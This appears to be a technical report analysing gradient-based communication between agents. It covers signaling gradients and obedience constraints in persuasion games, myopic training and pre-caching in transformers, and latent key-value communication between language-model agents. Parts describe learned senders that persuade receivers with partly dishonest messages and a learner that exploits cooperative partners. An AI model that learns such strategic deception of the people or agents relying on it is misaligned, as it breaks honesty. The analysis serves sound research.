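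Lin and colleagues make the point differently, by imagining a constant added to all the sender's rewards. They claim that the agents' total reward would then rise under their method but not under DIAL. But the sender receives the constant whatever happens, so adding it doesn't change which messages either method trains the sender to send, and it raises the total by the same amount under both. Reversing the sign of the sender's reward is a better test.

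The objection applies only when someone uses DIAL with individual rewards and expects the sender to look after itself.

### The sender's return multiplies two terms

Lin and colleagues' sender sees the state s and samples a message σ with probability φ(σ | s), which depends on the sender's weights η. The receiver sees an observation o and the message, and picks action a with probability π(a | o, σ), which depends on its own weights θ. Let W(s, a) be the sender's expected return after the receiver takes action a in state s, and V the sender's expected return overall. The signaling gradient is

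∂V/∂η ∝ E[ W(s, a) · ( ∂log φ(σ | s)/∂η + ∂log π(a | o, σ)/∂η ) ]

The message term, which contains φ, is the score-function gradient. The receiver term, which contains π, is a derivative that runs back from the receiver's action through the message. This term changes the message so that the receiver becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefited the sender.

For example, if the recruiter hires a weak student because of a letter, the message term makes such letters more likely, and the receiver term makes them more effective. Neither term includes the point the recruiter loses. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested gradient also has a receiver term, but no message term, because their agents don't sample their messages.

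### Does the formula count one effect twice?

In slides about the work, Lin and colleagues compare this formula with the ordinary policy gradient, which treats a message as an action:

E[ Q(s, σ) · ∂log φ(σ | s)/∂η ]

Here Q(s, σ) is the sender's expected return after sending σ in state s. Lin and colleagues call this gradient biased. They add, on a web page explaining the method, that treating a message as an action loses part of the chain of derivatives.

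The coin game was a counterexample, and the letter game is another, because Q(s, σ) averages over the receiver's actions. Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a share p of the weak ones, and the recruiter hires 90% of the students with a letter and 10% of those without. The professor's expected return per student is

J = 1/3 · 0.9 + 2/3 · [ p · 0.9 + (1 − p) · 0.1 ]

Its derivative with respect to p is 2/3 · (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.533. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each return by the derivative of a log-probability, which is 1/p for recommending a weak student and −1/(1 − p) for not doing so. Its average is

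2/3 · [ p · 0.9 · 1/p − (1 − p) · 0.1 · 1/(1 − p) ] = 0.533

This is the whole derivative, so nothing is missing.

In the proof of the signaling gradient, the sender's expected return is a sum over all messages and actions of φ(σ | s) · π(a | o, σ) times the return. Applying the product rule to this sum gives a receiver term, which contains the derivative of π with respect to the sender's weights η. In the sum, σ takes fixed values, such as "recommend" and "don't recommend". The recruiter hires 90% of recommended students whatever the professor's weights are, so this derivative is zero and the receiver term should disappear, but the proof keeps it.

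A later appendix explains how Lin and colleagues think the derivative can be nonzero. They split it into two products:

∂π/∂η = ∂π/∂σ · ∂σ/∂η + ∂π/∂θ · ∂θ/∂η

The product containing ∂σ/∂η assumes that the message changes smoothly with the sender's weights. Lin and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax to produce such messages. But if a message is a smooth function of the weights and independent noise, the receiver term already measures the message's full effect on the sender's return. Schulman and colleagues show that the score function and the pathwise derivative each give the complete gradient. An estimate needs both only if a weight affects the result along two paths, one through the probabilities of a sampled quantity and one that bypasses the sampling. The signaling gradient applies both to a single path, so it counts the message's effect twice.

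The product containing ∂θ/∂η describes how the sender's weights influence the receiver's future weights, since the receiver learns from the messages it gets. The ordinary policy gradient ignores this influence. In practice the signaling gradient does too, because Lin and colleagues leave this part to future work.

The double counting appears in the coin game with a noisy message and opposed interests. The message term and the receiver term each average about −0.393, and their sum is −0.786, twice the true derivative. This does little harm by itself, because the formula is only meant to be proportional to the gradient, and doubling every update has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

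With discrete messages, the two terms can differ. Suppose the recruiter's probability of hiring is a sigmoid function of the message that rises from 0.1 at σ = 0 to 0.9 at σ = 1. The rise is 0.8, but the slope at either end is only 0.396. A straight-through gradient uses the slope at the message sent, so the receiver term is 2/3 · 0.396 = 0.264. Adding the message term gives 0.797, about 1.5 times the true derivative. This factor depends on the receiver's network and can differ from one weight to another, so the update can also point in a slightly wrong direction. The signaling gradient is therefore biased in this example, unlike the ordinary policy gradient.

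A receiver term would be correct if the sender's weights affected the receiver's behaviour other than through the message. They do if the two agents share weights, or if the professor publishes the rule for writing letters. In the second case, a recruiter who reads that p has risen above 1/2 stops hiring, whichever letter arrives. But Lin and colleagues dropped the commitment assumption, and their receiver gets only the message and its own observation.

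The receiver term can still help by reducing noise relative to the average update. In the coin game, adding it to the message term doubles the average update but hardly changes the noise, so an accurate estimate takes fewer rounds. It takes about 65,000 rounds with the message term alone, about 16,000 with both terms, and 27 with the receiver term alone.

### Constraints that make following worthwhile

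To keep the receiver listening, Lin and colleagues add obedience constraints, a standard tool of information design. In the classical version, each message recommends an action. Let P(s) be the probability of state s and R(s, a) the receiver's payoff. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σₛ P(s) · φ(a | s) · [ R(s, a) − R(s, a′) ] ≥ 0

So when the sender recommends a, the receiver must do at least as well on average with a as with a′. For a letter that recommends hiring, the constraint is 1/3 − 2p/3 ≥ 0, so p can be at most 1/2.

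Lin and colleagues argue that recommending exact actions works badly when both agents are learning. An inexperienced sender gives poor orders, the receiver learns to ignore them, and neither can then escape alone. They therefore let messages carry information in any form, and require for every pair of messages σ and σ′ that

C(σ, σ′) = Σₛ d(s) · φ(σ | s) · Σₐ [ π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′) ] · W_R(s, a) ≥ 0

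where d(s) is how often state s occurs and W_R is the receiver's expected return. When the sender sends σ, the receiver must do at least as well by reacting to σ as it would by reacting as if it had received σ′. With the recruiter who hires 90% and 10%, C for the recommendation is 0.8 · (1/3 − 2p/3), which again limits p to 1/2.

If a constraint fails, the program adds the gradient of C, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, to the sender's update; otherwise the constraint adds nothing. The receiver's return therefore trains the messages only when following them would lower that return, whereas in DIAL the receiver's error trains every message.

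Lin and colleagues set the derivative of π with respect to η to zero when they compute the gradient of C, because σ and σ′ are fixed messages whose effects they want to compare. The proof of the signaling gradient also sums over fixed messages, so the same reasoning would remove the receiver term from that gradient. The double counting also matters more here, because doubling the gradient of the sender's return while leaving λ unchanged halves the relative weight of the constraints.

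The constraints don't rule out babbling. If the recruiter hires equally often with and without a letter, C is zero and the constraint holds. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest requiring the values of C to sum to at least some positive number ε.

In the letter game, the measure of honesty is the probability of sending message 1 for a strong student minus the probability of sending it for a weak one. Honesty rose with both ε and λ, and levelled off once λ exceeded 3.75 or ε exceeded 0.15. So this self-interested sender's honesty depends partly on the designer's settings.

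### Commitment or constraints sustain the letters

Lin and colleagues compared five ways of training the professor, with at least 15 runs each. The table lists the outcome each method approached and that outcome's theoretical payoffs per student.

| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Recruiter hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Signaling gradient | Recruiter hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
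| Policy gradient with constraints | Partly honest letters | just under 2/3 | just above 0 |
| Signaling gradient with constraints | Partly honest letters | just under 2/3 | just above 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The constraints accounted for all of the difference in results, and the signaling gradient performed the same as the policy gradient. Lin and colleagues say this is to be expected because the game has no sequence of connected states. But the bias they attribute to the policy gradient should appear even in a single step, since the product rule already produces the extra term there. The equal results are more consistent with an unbiased policy gradient.

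The DIAL result supports the altruism objection. With DIAL, the professor gave up about half of the possible reward, and the recruiter earned as much as it could have with perfect information.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, trained a persuasive professor without any gradient through the recruiter. Both agents used bandit algorithms, which try the available options and track the reward from each. The professor chose a letter-writing rule and kept to it for 50 students, and the recruiter saw the rule along with each letter.

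The professor soon settled on recommending every strong student and 45% of the weak ones, or on the same rule with the meanings of the two letters swapped. The professor's reward averaged 0.54 and the recruiter's 0.06. Always following the 45% rule against a rational recruiter would give 0.63 and 0.03, so the gap probably comes from continued exploration. A sender can therefore learn to persuade by trial and error from its own reward, if it commits to a rule the receiver can see.

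Sreenivas and Larson also allowed contracts, in which the sender demands a share c of the receiver's reward in exchange for information. The sender then maximises its own reward plus c times the receiver's, so the receiver's reward trains the messages even though no derivative passes between the agents. In the letter game, a contract doesn't make the professor honest, because each weak student hired still gives the professor a reward of 1 − c. Senders generally used contracts to take much of what the receivers gained from the information.

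### Two pirates and two islands

The second task, Reaching Goals, takes place on a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 grid with a red apple and a green apple. Only the receiver can move. It earns a reward for reaching the green apple, and the sender earns one when the receiver reaches the red apple. At every step, each agent also receives a penalty based on the receiver's distance from that agent's apple. The sender sees the whole map, while the receiver sees only its own position. Collected apples reappear elsewhere, and each episode lasts 50 steps.

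Lin and colleagues compare the agents to a navigator and a helmsman who want to sail to different islands. A navigator who always gives directions to their own island will lose the helmsman's trust. The navigator could instead direct the ship to their own island but detour to the helmsman's whenever it is closer. The helmsman then does better by following directions than by sailing at random.

Lin and colleagues found that the signaling gradient with constraints performed best, and they describe the signaling gradient as essential in this task. Training logs from the first author's account roughly show the difference, with one run per method on the larger map. Each log contains three unlabelled values. The third is the sum of the other two, so they are presumably the two agents' rewards and their total.

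The total was 55.8 for the signaling gradient with constraints (Yuelin301, *RG_map5_SGOC*, 2023), compared with −292.0 for the policy gradient with constraints (Yuelin301, *RG_map5_PGOC*, 2023) and −149.9 for DIAL (Yuelin301, *RG_map5_DIAL*, 2023).

The total is positive, but one agent earned 127.9 and the other −72.1. In the DIAL run, both agents' values were negative. The game's rules are the same for both apples, so if the sender had reliably guided the receiver to green apples, the receiver should have earned a reward close to 127.9. DIAL's agents apparently didn't learn to communicate well in this run, which is a different problem from altruism.

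Either bias or noise in the policy gradient could explain the large gap between the two constrained methods. The sender marks positions on a map, so it has many more possible messages than the professor, and the score function is noisier for larger messages. Training with the receiver term alone would help separate the two explanations. If noise is the problem, this should work at least as well as keeping the message term too.

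Lin and colleagues also made the agents short-sighted. They used a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward two steps away was weighted by only 0.01, although they report that values up to 0.8 also worked. They avoided far-sighted receivers because such receivers can bargain. A far-sighted recruiter can refuse to hire anyone until the letters become more honest, and it gives up little by doing so because it earns almost nothing from the professor's best rule.

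A receiver is also harder to persuade when it has better information of its own. Lin and colleagues found that, on the smaller map, the sender got less reward when the receiver could see its own position, and even less when it could also see the green apple.

### Differentiating one's own reward through estimated policies

To compute the receiver term, the sender's training program needs the receiver's network. In 2023, Lin and colleagues defended this access by arguing that the sender can practice with the receiver in a simulator and should then be able to persuade any rational agent. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), by Lin and a partly different group of colleagues, replaces this access with the learner's own estimates of the other agents' policies.

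In the donation game from that work, an agent that gives an amount a and then meets one future partner gets a return of

−c · a + b · π(φ(a))

where c is the cost of donating, b the multiplier on what a partner gives, φ the recipient's rating rule and π the future partner's donation rule. Its derivative with respect to the donation is

−c + b · π′(φ(a)) · φ′(a)

Let c = 1 and b = 2. If the rating rule has slope 0.8 and the partner's donation rule has slope 0.9, the derivative is −1 + 2 · 0.9 · 0.8 = +0.44, so the agent learns to donate more. If nobody responds to ratings, the derivative is −1 and the agent learns to donate less.

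The gradient comes only from the learner's own return, and no other agent's loss reaches the learner. The estimates have their own loss, the squared difference between the donations or ratings they predict and the ones the learner observed, but the program freezes them before it updates the learner's policy. The agent computes donations and ratings as real numbers, without sampling, so the gradient needs no message term and doesn't count anything twice.

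The method needs accurate slopes, which are harder to estimate than outputs. Under the Stern Judging rule, helping an agent with a bad reputation earns the donor a bad rating. The slope of the rating rule then becomes negative, for example −0.8, and the derivative above becomes −2.44. An estimate trained mostly on donations to well-regarded agents could miss this change of sign and encourage the learner to donate to agents with bad reputations. In the main experiment, however, the estimates matched direct access.

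The learner also rates others, and its ratings affect its own return less directly than its donations do. Lin and colleagues tested a version in which agents never met the same partner twice, so a rating could benefit the learner only through third parties. The learner's payoff fell from 99% to 79% of the full-cooperation level. It still adjusted its donations to the recipient's reputation, but it gave everyone the same rating. The gradient for its rating policy was five times smaller.

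In a version based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, the learner exploited partners with good reputations. Its training included neither an obedience constraint nor the partner's reward, so a partner's loss mattered only if it reduced the learner's own later reward.

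## Language-model positions with the gradient between them cut

The experiments with DIAL, CommNet and IC3Net cannot show how much the gradient passing back through messages contributes, because none of them removes only that gradient and leaves the messages as they are. Researchers have run that test on language models, where one network runs at every position in a text and later positions read activations from earlier ones.

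### Positions as senders and receivers

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at every position in a text. Most language models are transformers, which use the same weights at every position. Each layer updates the position's hidden state, and the hidden state after the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

Positions exchange information through attention, as TarMAC's agents do, with a key in place of TarMAC's signature. Each position reads only its own key and value and those of earlier positions, so information travels only forward through the text. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) points out that each hidden state therefore has to both predict the next token and supply the keys and values that later positions read.

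The model has a prediction loss at each position, which is the negative log-probability it assigned to the token that came next. Training lowers the average of these losses. Unless something blocks it, backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss at position 5 through attention into the computation at position 3. Position 3 is then like a sender, position 5 is like a receiver, and the keys and values from position 3 are like a message on a differentiable channel.

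The comparison of positions to communicating copies of an agent is this report's own, and it fails in two ways. Positions take no actions, and during training a prediction at position 3 doesn't affect the text that follows, because the program supplies the real text. Training therefore doesn't favour predictions that would make the following text easier to predict, as janus (2023) notes in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*.

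Positions also have no conflicting rewards. An earlier position's loss doesn't depend on anything that happens at a later one, so the later position's use of a message can't raise the sender's loss. Summing the individual losses of agents omits a message's effect on the sender's return through the receiver's action. Between positions, that effect is always zero, so the sum gives the complete gradient.

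The losses can still compete for capacity. A hidden state has a fixed size and the network does a fixed amount of computation at each position, so work that helps the prediction at position 5 may worsen the prediction at position 3.

### Two explanations for useful hidden states

To separate the two jobs, imagine that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the weights, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The gradient for the shared weights θ is then

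dL/dθ = Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ>ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

For a text with three positions, the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as used at 1 | own prediction | through attention | through attention |
| Weights as used at 2 | 0 | own prediction | through attention |
| Weights as used at 3 | 0 | 0 | own prediction |

The first sum in the formula contains the diagonal terms, and the second contains the off-diagonal terms, which train the computation at one position to reduce the loss at a later one.

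Hidden states contain information that later positions use, but this doesn't prove that the information comes from training with the off-diagonal terms. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be the ones that are useful at later positions.

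In an example from janus, a model reading a text that mentions the Eiffel Tower starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Retrieving the location is pre-caching if it has no bearing on that word, but it could be a breadcrumb if it helps a little to predict it.

Wu and colleagues test the two explanations with myopic training, which keeps the diagonal terms and drops the rest. The program copies the earlier hidden states, places a stop-gradient on the copy, and multiplies it by the key and value weights. Later positions read the result. The forward pass is unchanged. The key and value weights still learn from the loss at the reading position, because Wu and colleagues count them as part of the receiver.

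"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" calls the increase in loss from cutting the gradient between positions the myopia gap. A large gap indicates pre-caching, and a small one indicates breadcrumbs. The paper also proves that myopic training finds weights that are optimal for each position's own prediction, given what earlier positions supply. The proof assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl, which real networks don't have, so it supports the idea but doesn't guarantee the result in practice.

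janus had reported informal runs of this kind a year earlier, carried out at the company Conjecture. They compared four ordinary and four myopic transformers with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training did little harm to the smallest model, and the harm grew with size. janus published no figures and advised readers not to treat the runs as strong evidence. Wu and colleagues' study is therefore the first controlled test with published results.

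### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparing for later positions should help. Position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the switch is 0, the correct output is simply xₙ. If it is 1, the correct output is

sin(10·xₙ₋₁) + sin(10·xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10·xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can solve this task by computing sin(10·xₙ) at every position in its first layer and adding up ten of these values in its second. The output at a position doesn't depend on the sine of that position's own number. Without pre-caching, the second layer would have to compute a complicated function of ten numbers at once.

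The table gives the loss divided by p. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Myopic training does barely better than the constant output, and no better at p = 1. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, but the ordinary model still computes it.

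Wu and colleagues confirmed this with linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict a quantity from a hidden state. In the ordinary model, the probes could recover the sine of a position's own number after the first layer, but the earlier sines only after the second. A probe couldn't have computed the sine by itself, because xₙ and sin(10·xₙ) are almost uncorrelated.

### What the cut costs in ordinary text

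The result was very different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The last column of the table converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty.

| Model | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 30 |
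| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

Reading from earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, although no gradient from later positions reached earlier ones during its training. Most of what the GPT-2 model passes forward therefore appears to be breadcrumbs, features that earlier positions compute for their own predictions and that also help later ones.

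The remaining gap of 0.12 varies with position. The myopic model did slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, and fell behind as the passage got longer and there was more it could have prepared.

The gap could be small even if ordinary training made the current prediction much worse, as long as it made later ones better by nearly the same amount. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another model only on its current predictions, but gave it past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model. This model could use what the ordinary model had computed for later positions, but wasn't trained to prepare for them itself. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later positions adds only about 0.02 to the ordinary model's loss on current predictions.

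Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap grew with size. These runs started from published checkpoints that had already trained with the full gradient. A myopic model may have kept some of the preparation its checkpoint had learned, which would make the measured gap too small, or may not have had time to find replacements for what it lost, which would make the gap too large. Still, the trend agrees with janus's informal runs. Today's leading models are much larger and read far longer texts, so a gap measured on 64 tokens may be a poor guide to how they behave.

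Even in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the diagonal part of the gradient stayed larger than the off-diagonal part throughout training. A passage of 64 positions has only 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, so most of the off-diagonal terms must be small or cancel.

Cutting the gradient hurts performance more on tasks with long intermediate calculations. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%.

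Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of at most five digits with zeros, which are trivial to predict and so leave computation free for other work. Longer padding made the ordinary model more accurate, which suggests that it used the extra positions to work on the answer. The myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers instead fell from 39% with padding to five digits to 5% with padding to ten. Their explanation is that training did not reward the myopic model for calculating anything at the zeros, while the extra length made the relevant digits harder to find.

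### Giving each job its own activations

If the two jobs compete for the same hidden state, separating them should help. Monea and colleagues add an extra slot after every token. The token's own slot supplies lasting keys and values. The extra slot predicts the next token, and later positions can read that slot only for a short time. Both slots use the same weights. Adding the extra slots lowered the loss at every model size tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

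The extra slots also nearly double the computation, so Monea and colleagues included a control that has the same slots but uses them for both jobs. Separation beat this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. The growing advantage over a standard transformer therefore seems to come from the additional computation, while the benefit of separation stays at about 0.02. That is close to the drop in performance Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-2, although the data and methods differ.

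*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by having the computation that makes predictions write no keys or values. The hidden states that positions read have no output of their own, so they are trained only through the predictions that use them. This is almost the reverse of myopic training, because each sender's only task is, in effect, to write messages. In a model with one billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.896 to 2.867.

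But the standard model did better by 0.006 when it was given the same total number of arithmetic operations. Separating the two late in training avoided much of the extra computation and kept an advantage of 0.005 to 0.009. So the jobs appear to compete, but only slightly, in ordinary text.

### Untying the weights

Myopic training blocks gradients from later losses to earlier hidden states, but the positions still share weights. If the weights learn to compute a feature because it is useful at position 15, they may also compute it at position 5. A stop-gradient on the message in the coin game had the same limitation, since the sender's hints still became clearer when the weights were shared.

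Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separate the two routes by also untying the weights, using one set before a chosen position and another after it. Later positions can still attend to the keys and values from before the split. With the weights untied and the gradient cut, the text after the split cannot affect the training of the first set of weights.

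They tested all four combinations on two small tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten that depend on them. In Majority, the later tokens come from whichever token was most frequent among the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they come from whichever token most often followed the letter A. Because the first ten tokens are random, neither the running majority nor the positions of the As helps predict them.

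The table shows accuracy on the first token of the second half. In the untied models, the weights change after the tenth token. The table also shows the corresponding update to the weight that produces the hint in the coin game when both agents' objectives favor a correct guess.

| Weights | Gradient between positions | Coin game | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Intact | +0.786 | 1.00 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
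| Untied | Intact | +0.393 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared | Cut | +0.393 | 1.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |
| Untied | Cut | 0 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |

Majority hardly needs either route, because a later position can count the earlier tokens directly. In Conditioned Majority, the first layer has to mark every token that follows an A, and the second has to count the marked tokens. A position's mark doesn't help its own prediction unless other positions have already made their marks. If the gradient between positions is cut, no position learns to make the mark, so weight sharing can't spread it to the others. The network fails the sine task for the same reason.

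Sharing weights matters when a feature is useful somewhere in the text. Rofin and colleagues used linear probes to look for the running majority during the first ten tokens, where it doesn't yet help with prediction. The probes did worst with untied weights and a cut gradient, and either sharing the weights or restoring the gradient improved them. With shared weights, the network learns to compute the majority from training on the second half, and the same weights then compute it in the first half too.

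The gradient through attention lets the network learn preparatory steps that no position needs for its own prediction. Separately, because positions share weights, features needed at some positions are also computed at positions that don't need them. Cutting this gradient removes only the first effect.

### Tracing a feature to its source

Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each route contributed in networks that trained normally. They trained a model once and used a probe to find the direction in the hidden state that represents a feature. Then they repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order, and measured at every update how far each part of the gradient moved the feature toward its final value.

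The gradient can be split into three parts for each hidden state. The direct part comes from that position's own prediction, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the hidden state. The shared part is everything that changes the same weights without passing through this hidden state.

They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. The transformer sees only lists of moves, but probes can recover much of the board from its hidden states. Only some squares matter for the next move, because changing who owns them would change which moves are legal. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's total contribution. A positive value means that the part helped the feature develop.

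| Part of the gradient | Squares that matter now | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't matter yet, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero. The other two contributions both help, and the shared one appears to help more. This explains why the network represents these squares at all, and why it represents them less accurately than the squares it needs immediately. The results come from one training run and varied a lot between positions.

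The shared part includes pre-caching at other positions, since those gradients change the same weights without passing through the hidden state under study. A feature with a large shared contribution might therefore still disappear if the gradient were cut everywhere. Only experiments that cut the gradient, like those with the two majority tasks, can show whether it would.

### Grammar survives the cut

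In a small language model trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes still recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as before. Those features directly help predict the next token, so they don't depend on later losses. In the middle layers, however, the feature for how far a token was into the whole story depended more on later losses than on the current one.

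The increase of 0.76 is more than six times the gap that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the two figures come from different cuts. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the program has computed the keys and values, so a later position's loss can't train the key and value weights through its reading of earlier positions. Wu and colleagues stopped it one step earlier, so those weights kept learning. In terms of agents, the stricter cut also removes some of the receiver's training in how to read messages. The story model was also tiny and trained briefly, which could account for part of the difference.

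### Looking ahead without preparing

A hidden state can contain information about later tokens even if no loss at a later position trained it. janus points out that predicting the next move well in a chess transcript requires working out how the opponent might respond. This look-ahead helps the current prediction, so myopic training would leave it in place.

Rofin and colleagues found evidence for this in Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter Google model. They removed individual features from its hidden states and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features that affected one much more than the other were often related to code or formal structure. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead. It relied less on the features that mainly affected later predictions. Those features may store information that later positions still have to process,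 in which case a linear map couldn't read a future token from them.

How far ahead the hidden states encode the output also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), before they began their output, models that generated strings from a formal grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models that had to find a path also encoded much later ones.

These findings weaken one argument for myopic training. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret because everything they compute at a position would help predict the next token. The stop-gradient removes the incentive to prepare for later positions, but if the weights are shared, the model can still compute features at one position that are useful only at others, as the myopic model with shared weights did in the Majority task.

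## Language-model agents that pass hidden states to each other

Gradients pass from later positions to earlier ones within a language model unless a researcher blocks them. They normally can't pass between separate language-model agents, because the agents write to each other in text. Passing hidden states instead makes a cross-agent gradient possible, but most systems that do this involve no training, so they never compute one.

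### Why text stops the gradient

Suppose a planner writes a plan, and a solver reads it and answers a question. The planner samples each token, and the solver looks up that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it as an input. As with any sampled symbol, the gradient of the solver's loss can't pass back through the token to the planner's weights. The score-function gradient could still train the planner, but a plan can be hundreds of tokens long, so the estimate would be very noisy.

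A program could instead send a blend of embeddings weighted by the planner's probabilities. This restores the derivative, but it can be very small. If a token has probability p, the derivative of p with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, prove more generally that when a model is confident about its tokens, the derivative through text is close to zero, whereas the derivative through the small network that links their agents stays close to 1. The theorem presumably treats text as a smooth blend, since picking a single token has no derivative.

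Agents can communicate without tokens in two ways. The receiver can take the sender's hidden states as input embeddings, or it can take the sender's key-value cache, which stores the keys and values for every token at every layer. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that a transformer generates text from this cache rather than from the tokens themselves. A program can therefore join the sender's cache to the receiver's, and the receiver will attend to both.

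Attention is differentiable, so gradients can pass back through the cache. But using them to train the sender also requires a loss at the receiver, a record of the sender's computation, and trainable parameters on the sender's side.

### Most of these systems need no training

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 17 methods for passing internal states between language-model agents and lists 13 as training-free. The true number is probably 12, because Liu describes one of the 13, ThoughtComm, as using a learnable gate. The channels in the training-free methods could carry a gradient, but these methods have no loss to produce one.

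*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Zou, Yang and colleagues, introduced LatentMAS, the best-known example. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. After several such steps, it passes its cache of keys and values to the next agent. This can work without further training because all the agents run the same model, which has already learned to read its own keys and values.

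Training-free methods can also connect different models. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed formula to map the sender's hidden states into the receiver's input space. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) introduces CacheFuse, which blends the caches of two models with a single scalar weight.

An untrained cache can convey exact information. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, showed only the sender a list of four made-up names and their code words, then asked the receiver which name went with a given code word. With LatentMAS's cache, a model with eight billion parameters answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had seen an irrelevant list, the receiver was right about 24% of the time, which is roughly chance.

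In ordinary benchmarks, however, the receiver sees the whole question and could answer it alone. Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver a cache from a different question and found that accuracy changed by less than 2.8 points, which is LatentMAS's reported gain over text. In a medical test, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache but hardly used its specific contents. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) also concludes that overall accuracy doesn't show what the messages contribute. Trained systems need the same check because their designers mostly use similar benchmarks.

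### DiffMAS: one loss at the end of the line

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add training to this kind of system in *Learning to Communicate*. In their system, DiffMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. All four run the same pretrained model with different prompts.

1. The planner reads the question, takes a fixed number of steps without choosing tokens, and adds the resulting keys and values to a shared cache.
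2. The critic reads the question and the cache, then adds its own segment. The refiner does the same.
3. The solver reads the question and the full cache, then writes the answer in text.

The only loss is the solver's:

L = −log p(y* | x, Z)

Here x is the question, Z the full cache and y* the correct solution. The pretrained weights W stay frozen. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two small matrices to a large one:

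W + 2·B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 65,500.

To see which agents the loss trains, imagine that each agent i has its own copy δᵢ of the adapter. The gradient for the shared adapter δ is then

dL/dδ = ∂L/∂δ₁ + ∂L/∂δ₂ + ∂L/∂δ₃ + ∂L/∂δ₄

The term for δ₄ trains the solver to read the cache and answer. The other three terms are cross-agent gradients, which train the planner, critic and refiner to write segments that help the solver. In the planner's term, the gradient flows directly through the solver's attention to the planner's segment, and indirectly through the segments that the critic and refiner wrote after reading it.

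Yu and colleagues argue that keeping every segment protects the gradient for early agents. If each agent instead replaced the previous message with a new one, and each replacement halved the gradient, the first of four messages would receive an eighth of the gradient at the last. A growing cache doesn't shrink the gradient this way. But their proof shows only that the gradient for one segment can't exceed the gradient for the whole cache, so the planner's share could still be too small to be useful. As in TarMAC, a segment that gets little attention also receives little gradient by the direct route.

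### Does the gradient reach the first three agents?

Yu and colleagues describe the training in two ways that seem to conflict. They write in the main text that gradients pass through all stages, and in an appendix that training adapts how the earlier agents encode information. But in the caption to their diagram, they write that the first three agents extend the cache "without gradient updates" and that training updates only the final agent's LoRA parameters.

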